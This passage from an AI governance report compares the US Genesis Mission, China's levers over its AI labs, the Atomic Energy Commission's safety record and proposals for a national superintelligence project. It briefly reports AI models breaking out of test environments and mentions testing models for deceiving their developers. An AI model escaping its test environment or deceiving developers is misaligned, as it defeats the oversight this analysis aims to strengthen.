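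A physicist who uses a company's model through the new platform learns what it can do in physics, but much less about whether it would deceive its developers. People learn more about this by training a model, which is one reason for the department to expand its own modelling work. Unlike Britain's Alignment Project, Genesis mainly pays people to use AI, so they won't automatically learn how to test for loss of control. The department could also assign some of its specialists to that testing.

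The drawbacks are faster development and a government that wants the programme to succeed. In his order, Trump promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development" and presents the work as part of a race for global dominance. At its present size, the mission probably does little to speed up frontier training, given what private labs spend. It could matter more if its automated laboratories and research agents worked well, because companies could use similar methods to improve AI itself.

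For now the gain in expertise seems worth the small acceleration. The department's political stake in the program is more troubling, because having promised to double scientific productivity, it will find it awkward to report that one of its models is unsafe. The order requires an annual report to the president on subjects that include the platform's capabilities, research results and partnerships, but not accidents or dangerous abilities. If Congress passes the law Gil wants, it could require the report to cover those as well and to go to its own committees too.

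## China: one state that funds, directs and regulates private AI labs

China's leading AI labs, like America's, are mostly private companies. The bodies that invest in them, license their products and decide whether their staff may travel all answer to the Communist Party's leadership, and so do the courts. The American agencies that fund, buy and restrict AI share one president, but Congress controls their money and courts can overrule them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls China's approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize a lab because it has many other ways to make one work as a national asset.

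| Channel | Who acts | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Filing of public AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and its local offices | The launch or continued sale of a service in China |
| Investment | National and local state funds, state-owned companies | Further state money |
| Compute | Central planners and state-owned companies | A lab's use of state computing centres |
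| Subsidies | City and provincial governments | Grants and cheap computing time |
| Party organisation | Party branches inside companies | Nothing formally, in a private company |
| Foreign deals | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner | A foreign takeover or investment |
| Travel | Central government agencies | A founder's or engineer's departure from China |

### Filing before launch

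The CAC's rules apply to public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, including any general chatbot. A company that trains or adapts its own model must complete a security assessment and file the service. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model only has to register the app through a local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed filing. Four months later the total was 988, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, so regulators were clearing about eleven a week. That is too fast to examine frontier models in any depth, though many of these services are probably small or adapted from other companies' models.

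The assessment mostly concerns what a model tells its users. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values". The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive services such as medical advice. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, but a model could answer every question acceptably and still be able to break into a power company's network.

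According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC can take down a service that hasn't filed, and is more likely to do so if the service has many users or produces illegal content. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI exclude research and development that doesn't serve the Chinese public, so a lab can train a model and use it internally to build the next one without filing anything. Some lawyers think labs can do much the same under the EU's AI Act. A takedown also can't recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

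### Money, chips and party branches

State-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79% the year before, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). The money comes from national funds, local investment companies and state-owned businesses, which have different goals. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*, an analysis of the CAC's filing records, found that private companies drive AI development and that local governments compete for them with financial support. Several cities offer start-ups vouchers for computing time. A mayor who has spent public money to attract a lab has a reason to argue against closing it, so even a one-party state has some of the divisions found in Washington.

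Control of compute could give officials leverage over research itself, which filing requirements do not. The Cairo Review reports that the commission supervising centrally owned companies is pressing them to build more computing capacity. China's current five-year plan also provides for the state to buy and lease computing services and to monitor and allocate capacity nationally. Officials could slow a lab that relied on this capacity by allocating it to others, but they would have less leverage over a lab with its own chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator, the CAC, had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers.

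The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. In a private company, the branch promotes party policy and monitors whether the firm obeys the law, but it has no formal veto over a product or a training run. It may still help officials learn what a lab is doing and pass on their wishes. There is little documentation of how much party branches matter inside AI labs. The Cairo Review lists "deeper party-state embedding" among the steps Beijing might take in a crisis, which suggests that the party could go much further than it has.

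### Foreign buyers and travel bans

The clearest recent use of state power came on 27 April 2026, when the NDRC's security-review office prohibited Meta from buying Manus, a company that makes AI agents. It told the parties to undo the $2 billion deal. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under rules dating from 2021. Two of Manus's founders had been unable to leave China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

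Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other regulators had also told the labs Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American money unless the government approved it (The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*). The NDRC replied that it had "never required" technology companies to reject foreign investment, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*. Both statements could be true, since the labs could still accept American money with approval.

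Some of China's travel limits are set out in published rules, while others have been reported by unnamed sources. Since 15 September the State Council, China's cabinet, has allowed exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, warned that officials could define the offences vaguely and change them easily. Bloomberg's unnamed sources described stricter treatment of AI specialists, saying that the government had restricted foreign travel by leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of 2026, and that the spouses and children of some executives now needed permission too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

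### DeepSeek's owners and obligations

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was its only funder until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). High-Flyer had stockpiled Nvidia chips before American export controls took effect in 2022, and DeepSeek later used those chips. DeepSeek's R1 model startled investors in January 2025, and the lab owed that success mainly to private money.

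DeepSeek took its first outside investment in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) at a valuation of 400 billion yuan, including the new money. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang supplied 20 billion yuan himself, although people had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round. On those figures, the other investors together bought about 7.5% of the company. Liang, who is still aiming for AGI, told them that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

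State investors put heavy funding into DeepSeek in October, in a second round of nearly $16 billion (The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, says that 27% of the round came from state-owned investors, including about $150 million from a national AI fund, but doesn't give a source for the 27% figure. If it is right, the state paid about $4 billion. Unless DeepSeek had lost value since June, that would have bought less than 6% of the company, close to the 5% that Altman reportedly wanted American labs to hand over. Most of the state's power over the lab must therefore come from something other than this stake.

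The CAC used some of that power in September, after Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude by secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to it. The CAC summoned all seven within two weeks of the accusation, according to a report in The Information summarised in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). It was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot because their users' data might have reached Anthropic, and it had questioned staff at both. Alibaba accounted for about 151 million of the 190 million exchanges Anthropic counted and DeepSeek for 12 million, but Anthropic's report included examples that drew attention to DeepSeek and Moonshot. The CAC had not decided on a penalty.

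The Chinese government's known requirements of DeepSeek concern censorship, user data and keeping experts in the country. DeepSeek's safety work looks weak by comparison. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American lab xAI and the French lab Mistral. Beijing had no particular reason to act on grades from an American campaign group, but DeepSeek could fail that assessment and remain in good standing with its regulator.

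### Rules on loss of control and severe misuse

Chinese officials and their advisers treat these dangers as serious in their published documents. In September 2025, TC260, the country's main AI standards body, published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as evidence of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The framework also covers AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. However, it is guidance that labs are not legally required to follow.

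Later documents added detail but few binding requirements. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI without creating new legal duties, and guidelines on AI emergencies referred only briefly to frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and tests AI safety. A TC260 report on AI agents proposed limiting their autonomy and giving people ways to intervene. It recommended eight new standards, six of them within one or two years (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Another draft standard would sort AI applications into five levels of risk (China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*).

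China is also developing its safety testing. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a research network launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A large state-backed testing body has since added frontier risks to its safety benchmark (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). But none of these published measures requires developers to test a model for loss of control, or for help with weapons, before releasing it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. That ranking is hard to defend after the summer of 2026, when American models broke out of their test environments.

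### Evidence for a national superintelligence project

Public documents don't establish that China has a national project or soon will, though some American writers use that claim to argue for an American one. The five-year plan expands state computing, and the "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industry and public services. A 2025 law reaffirms the role of private companies in the economy. Beijing's city government supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which openly pursues AGI, but the institute is one research centre among many, and the filing records show development spread across competing companies.

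The case that China has a hidden state project, or is planning one, relies on inference. A government that restricts engineers' travel, buys into DeepSeek and plans to allocate computing power nationally could be preparing to merge the labs, or it could just be protecting a valuable industry from American buyers and chip controls. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, and argues that a heavy-handed takeover could drive away the researchers who make the labs valuable.

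Secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude about whether China has a single superintelligence project, as the Manhattan Project showed. But a secret project would need many scarce chips and probably engineers who now work for private labs. If a large one were under way, outsiders might notice well-known researchers leaving those labs together, or companies losing computing time they had counted on. Most likely, China has no single project now but could assemble one faster than the United States could.

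### Could Beijing order a halt?

The state could also use these powers to stop a project. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted what would then have been the largest stock market flotation in history, that of the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. If Xi Jinping decided that a training run was too dangerous, officials could instruct the lab's founder directly, cut off state computing and withdraw the lab's products, and judges would be unlikely to delay them. It would hardly matter that the filing rules exclude research. This is an advantage over the American and European systems, where a lab could spend months arguing about whether the law covered an unreleased model.

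Officials would first have to learn of the danger, though, and filing tells them little about models inside a lab. They would also have to want to stop. The Cairo Review suggests five conditions under which Beijing might take much harder control:

- a vital lab resists state guidance
- a serious safety or political incident occurs
- war or an acute crisis breaks out
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities
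- the state loses control of the labs' computing power

Safety appears in only one of these, alongside political unrest. If American labs pulled ahead, Beijing would probably take control to speed up the work.

Organisations in China still publish unfavourable technical findings about AI safety, although critics of combined control argue that it silences the people who might warn the leadership. Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, for cyber, biological and chemical risks and loss of control (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also published tests showing that most coding models lacked adequate protection against use in cyberattacks.

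Criticising the government's own decisions is much riskier. Jack Ma, Ant's founder, attacked financial regulators in a speech days before they stopped the company's flotation, and he then largely disappeared from public view for months. An AI researcher who needs permission to go abroad has good reason to avoid such criticism. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic, the company sued and a judge made officials' emails public, but a Chinese lab that refused a military request could not expect to be able to sue or to see such emails released.

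Political aims also affect what officials mean by safety. Under the filing system, a chatbot that truthfully describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square counts as unsafe, and a lab has to prevent such answers before it can launch. Checking for them takes up testers' time and makes the results harder to interpret. If a foreign government hears that a Chinese model has passed its security assessment, it learns that the model is politically acceptable but very little about whether people can control it.

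## The US Atomic Energy Commission: a body that both built and regulated

China's leaders can fund, direct and stop AI labs because every organization involved answers to them. The United States once gave a single civilian agency a similar range of powers over nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, until Congress voted in 1974 to break it up. It inherited the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, which some people propose as the model for a national AI project. The AEC's record therefore offers some guide to what happens to oversight after such a project succeeds.

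### Powers under two laws

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress admitted that nobody could yet tell how civilian use of atomic energy would affect society. It put five civilian commissioners in charge and gave priority to weapons and secrecy. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the law gave the government a virtual monopoly on atomic energy and allowed no private commercial use. The government owned the fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that made it.

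A second Act, in 1954, let companies build and own reactors. Officials feared losing what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, although the country was not yet short of energy. The AEC now had to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers, while continuing to make weapons. It still owned the fuel and leased it to power companies, but waived the charge for seven years for those that joined its demonstration programme.

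A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. The AEC's regulatory staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examined each application. Under the AEC's dual mandate, the commissioners who made the final decision were also responsible for getting reactors built. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology at birth.

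In an early case, the AEC put developing nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, then granted the permit by three votes to one. A commissioner in the majority explained that waiting "might delay a very important program". In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

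### The emergency cooling dispute

A larger dispute followed when power companies began ordering many more reactors and much bigger ones. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within about a minute. Otherwise the fuel melts, and it could get through the steel vessel around it within an hour and the concrete floor of the containment building within about a day. The AEC had relied on that building as the last barrier, but in 1967 its own task force concluded that it might not hold. Public safety then depended heavily on the emergency cooling.

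In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tried emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. This contradicted the computer calculations designers had used. It didn't prove that real systems would fail, because the model was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core.

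Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the results quiet and at first withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Power companies were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the fast breeder programme. In June 1971 the AEC published "interim criteria" for emergency cooling before its task force had finished studying the problem.

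The AEC's own specialists had serious doubts about these criteria. The fullest account is *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1974 chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. They sympathised with the AEC's critics, but they quote the hearing transcripts at length, and Walker and Wellock, who worked for the AEC's successor, agree with them on the main events.

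Morris Rosen headed the AEC branch that assessed how reactor systems would perform. On 1 June 1971 he and his deputy told the task force that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance with enough assurance to license reactors. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the criteria allowed. The AEC cancelled funding for those experiments that June. Milton Shaw, who ran both reactor development and reactor safety research, had his office remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors from the Idaho reports before publication.

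### How the doubts came out

A citizens' group in Chicago told the Union of Concerned Scientists, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about the Idaho tests. The Union publicised them in July 1971, and two national television networks reported the story that evening. When three of its members visited Oak Ridge in November, they were surprised that the staff largely agreed with them. A licensing board for a reactor near New York then questioned the criteria too, and the AEC agreed to hold a national hearing. It opened in January 1972 and took up 135 days.

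The AEC had most of the advantages in the rule-making hearing. Its employees made up the hearing board, according to Ford and Kendall (1974), an economist and a physicist who argued the technical case for 60 citizens' groups. The critics could not subpoena documents or witnesses. The outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) stayed away. Their chairman, Siess (1972), wrote in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that the committee would make its advice public only in written consensus reports.

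But the critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released many internal staff memos. Other documents arrived in unmarked envelopes. One of the AEC's legal staff accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses, which included "Never disagree with established policy." Under questioning, an Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his concerns. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office edited the reports to avoid public inquiries. Haire later lost that job. The AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory post in the month the hearing began.

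In autumn 1972, while the hearing was still going on, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with licensing 17 new plants. The final rule the commissioners issued in December 1973 was only slightly stricter than the interim one.

Later experiments on the cooling systems, which began in 1978 at a larger test reactor in Idaho, showed that the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. In 1988 the government allowed companies to use more realistic calculations. The AEC may well have been right that the risk was small, but in 1971 it had no good way of knowing this, and it had just stopped funding some of the experiments that could have shown whether it was right.

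The AEC had full access to information and employed many of the best specialists in the world. Kendall told the hearing that the difficulty with the Oak Ridge staff was "that they are not heard", not that they lacked knowledge. The AEC had tried to protect its regulators by separating them from the promotional side in 1961 and moving them to different premises in 1963. This didn't help much, because the same commissioners oversaw both sides and the development division still controlled the safety research. An AI agency that put its testers in a separate office but let its development chief set their budget could expect similar trouble.

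### The Joint Committee

Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber and, on paper, unusually strong powers. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which examined the committee as a possible model for overseeing intelligence, lists these powers: all nuclear legislation went through the committee, the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed" by law, and it could see secret data that no other committee could. It averaged about 20 staff, while most committees were limited to ten.

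This access made the Joint Committee powerful within Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many atomic weapons the military had, and where they were, only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. His case also shows the drawback of the arrangement, which left nearly everyone else in Congress to take the committee's word.

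The committee did defend its right to information. After the dispute over the Detroit reactor, the committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, got a law passed that required public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the outside experts' reports. The AEC disliked these reforms, but Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, under which the government would insure reactor owners for up to $500 million beyond their private insurance.

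The committee agreed with the AEC on the programme's purpose, though, and often wanted faster progress. In 1956 two of its members proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself. Time's *Dangerous Deadlock* had called the committee an effective "board of directors" for the atomic programme. Like a board, it wanted the enterprise to succeed, and senior members stood by Shaw in 1972 when a colleague tried to take safety research away from him. The AEC's next chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took it away in May 1973, and Shaw resigned soon afterwards.

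A committee with access to secret information might work better for AI if some of its members were unenthusiastic about the project and other committees could check its conclusions. Congress made such checks easier in 1974, when it passed a bill to give other committees and members available nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Commission, then in its last months, did not object. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

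### The split of 1974

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act divided the AEC into two agencies, which began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over development, and in 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy, which now runs the Genesis Mission. According to the NRC, Congress acted after widespread criticism that the AEC's dual mandate was a conflict of interest.

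The NRC's independence did not prevent every failure. In 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. In later decades, critics more often complained that the agency was too slow. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform it, up to a 2024 law and an executive order from President Trump. A body that only regulates has a reason to be too cautious, because it takes the blame for accidents and gets little credit for cheap electricity. Excessive caution does harm, but Congress and the president can see long delays and press for change, whereas the AEC's bias led it to hide evidence.

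The split removed the conflict of interest for private reactors, which the NRC now licensed, but largely left it in place for the government's weapons plants. Those plants stayed with the development agency, which mostly supervised its own safety. In 1988 Congress set up an outside board to examine them, but the board could only make recommendations, not enforce them.

### Do governments obey their own rules?

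The weapons plants are an extreme case, but ordinary public services show a milder form of the same problem. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same federal laws. The Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

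Their statistical models allowed for differences between states and years, local poverty and unemployment, past violations, and features such as a facility's size.

| Law | Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Any violation during the year | 9% more likely |
| Clean Air Act | High-priority violation | 20% more likely |
| Clean Air Act | Any punishment after a violation | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
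| Clean Air Act | Fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Health violations | 14% more |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Monitoring violations | 29% more |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large air polluters, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. There is fairly good evidence that public bodies break the rules more often, but the claim that they escape punishment rests mainly on the result for fines.

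The widest gap was in monitoring violations, such as failing to take water samples on time or report problems quickly. This is a concern for public AI projects, because their overseers would probably depend on the builders' own tests and incident reports.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay. A fine on a public body falls on the taxpayers whom the regulator is supposed to protect. The regulator may also be unable to close a public body. Teodoro and Konisky (2015) note in *Environmental Regulation*, a short summary of the research, that the environmental regulator could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Public bodies also have allies who can change the law. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court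 over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam.

Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Most of the public water utilities belonged to local governments, and a town waterworks is very different from a national AI project. The difference between public and private compliance could be larger for AI, since a federal regulator outranks a town but would have to confront a project the president had made a priority. But a government that depends on a private AI lab may find the lab almost as hard to punish as a public agency.

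### The nuclear comparison and its limits

Writers on AI often look to nuclear history for lessons. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the two technologies on the grounds that both can cause irreversible catastrophes and have both peaceful and harmful uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium for reactors or bombs. This comparison is encouraging for regulators because both activities need a lot of specialised equipment, which officials can find and count.

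The comparison with nuclear material works much less well once a model has been trained. Fissile material is scarce, and a thief who takes some leaves less behind, so inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves a plant and look for a shortfall. International inspectors use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a rough measure of what a bomb might need. Model weights are data, and copying them leaves the original in place. The weights of Apertus, the Swiss public model, take up about 140 gigabytes in their usual format and fit on a cheap memory stick. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the public release of weights, which lets people use a model without the computing power needed to train it. Chips are also harder to track across borders than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive.

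The AEC's control of the fuel has no good equivalent in AI. A government could own every large data centre and still lose control of a model that someone had copied. It would have to prevent the theft or release, so security inside the labs matters more than any later inventory of copies.

These differences matter less for lessons about institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, found that writers use the comparison for several purposes that don't depend on the technologies being alike. The conflict created by a dual mandate, for example, would also arise in an agency that both promoted and inspected railways. It could easily arise in AI too. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would place a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow.

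The usual argument for keeping the two jobs together was expertise. After the dispute over the Detroit reactor, the Joint Committee's staff advised against separate agencies, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Governments find it even harder to recruit qualified people in AI, where most specialists work for private companies. But Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited them without building frontier models, so a government does not need to run its own superintelligence project to hire people who understand one.

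A similar dispute over advanced AI would be harder to make public in the way the cooling dispute was. The civilian reactor programme had been unclassified for years, so outsiders could visit Oak Ridge, read its reports and question its staff in a public hearing. The Freedom of Information Act gave them a right to request the AEC's internal memos, but it does not apply to the files of a private AI lab. A government-run project would be subject to the Act, but officials could classify its test results and lawfully withhold them.

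## Proposals for one national superintelligence project

A centralised project is a single government-led effort that replaces or absorbs competing AI labs. The United States doesn't have one, but in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also called for long-term federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top military priority for their supplies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) took the recommendation as a sign that the idea was gaining influence, although it had not yet changed policy much.

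### The case for centralising

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller argument five months earlier in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

He worries most about theft. If Chinese spies copied a lab's weights and its best ideas, America would lose its lead. Its safety precautions would be worthless too, because a less careful state would have the same system. Competition between American labs also makes it hard for any of them to stop, whereas a project with a clear lead could use some of it to make its system safe.

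Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could manage the development of superintelligence. He imagines a crisis in which tests of a new model are ambiguous and its builders are considering a three-month delay when a report arrives that China has stolen the weights. Someone has to decide quickly on bad information, which he thinks is closer to fighting a war than to applying a safety standard. He also thinks superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon, and that an elected government should command it. He suggests that once the United States was ahead, it could offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for a promise not to build their own.

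He presents this mainly as a forecast. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and a project to be under way by 2028. The mood has changed roughly when he expected, but Trump has ruled out nationalising the labs.

The research group Forethought doubts that centralisation is inevitable. Training costs may rise until only a few companies can compete, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a second project can still be profitable if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. Governments can also get what they want through contracts and partnerships, or by privately holding models back, as US officials reportedly have.

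### Assembling the project

Aschenbrenner expects the labs, the big cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, which would be less drastic than a military takeover of a lab. The companies would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and would work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. The project would use every chip it could get and build a computing cluster costing about a trillion dollars.

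He wants allies to join, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear research and promised not to use the bomb on anyone without each other's consent. He also wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. Companies could sell civilian products once the danger had passed.

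The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the cost of a national superintelligence project. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took 0.4% of US national output, which would be about $100 billion today, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. Alphabet alone already spends nearly that much in a year.

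Aschenbrenner writes that the labs will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). Officials would have good reasons to want at least the appearance of consent. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts normally measure by market value. At their late-2026 valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI alone might cost about $3 trillion. That is more than half of what the federal government collects in a year, and it leaves out Google's AI business.

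The US government would also have to pay to take over a company temporarily. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owners' compensation should cover lost customers as well as the use of the plant. In 1984 the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, so the government might have to pay for copying a model's weights even if it took no chips. Confiscating a lab without payment would probably require a constitutional amendment.

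The president would also need legal authority to act. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to run most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened to close them. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do this without Congress. Lawyers still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which he argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes.

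A law creating an AI project would therefore put the president in a much stronger legal position, though the government would still have to pay for what it took. Without one, officials would have to rely on existing law. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers dispute this. Given the export order of June 2026, officials might still try it.

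The steel companies got their mills back eight weeks after Truman ordered them seized, and could carry on as before. An AI lab might win its case just as quickly and still lose control of its technology. A judge could order the government to delete its copy of the weights, but by then officials might have used the model to help train another.

The US government can't force researchers to join a national project, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. Many of them are foreign citizens who would struggle to get a security clearance, and others might not want to work under guard. Competition law is another obstacle because merging all the leading labs would create a monopoly, though Congress could grant an exemption.

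### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous, and sets three priorities for its leaders: keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay willing to give up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after success. She then proposes seven features:

1. Early reporting. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, each time they scale up a model's computing power by a set factor, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff can dispute a decision before an expert panel, through a representative who keeps them anonymous.
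2. Pauses. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run for a short time, and so can the president. Longer pauses need more senior approval.
3. A board with binding powers. Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the authority to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use in research.
4. Audit and risk monitoring. Auditors check that people follow the safety rules and that the rules work. A separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe before each major step.
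5. An intelligence and planning office. It tracks China's progress and prepares for crises such as the theft of the weights or a threat of war. It stays separate from the builders, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster.
6. A verification project. Researchers at a national laboratory develop ways to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
7. A plan for automated research. The board decides how much authority AI systems may have over the development of their successors, and sets a limit on how much they may speed it up.

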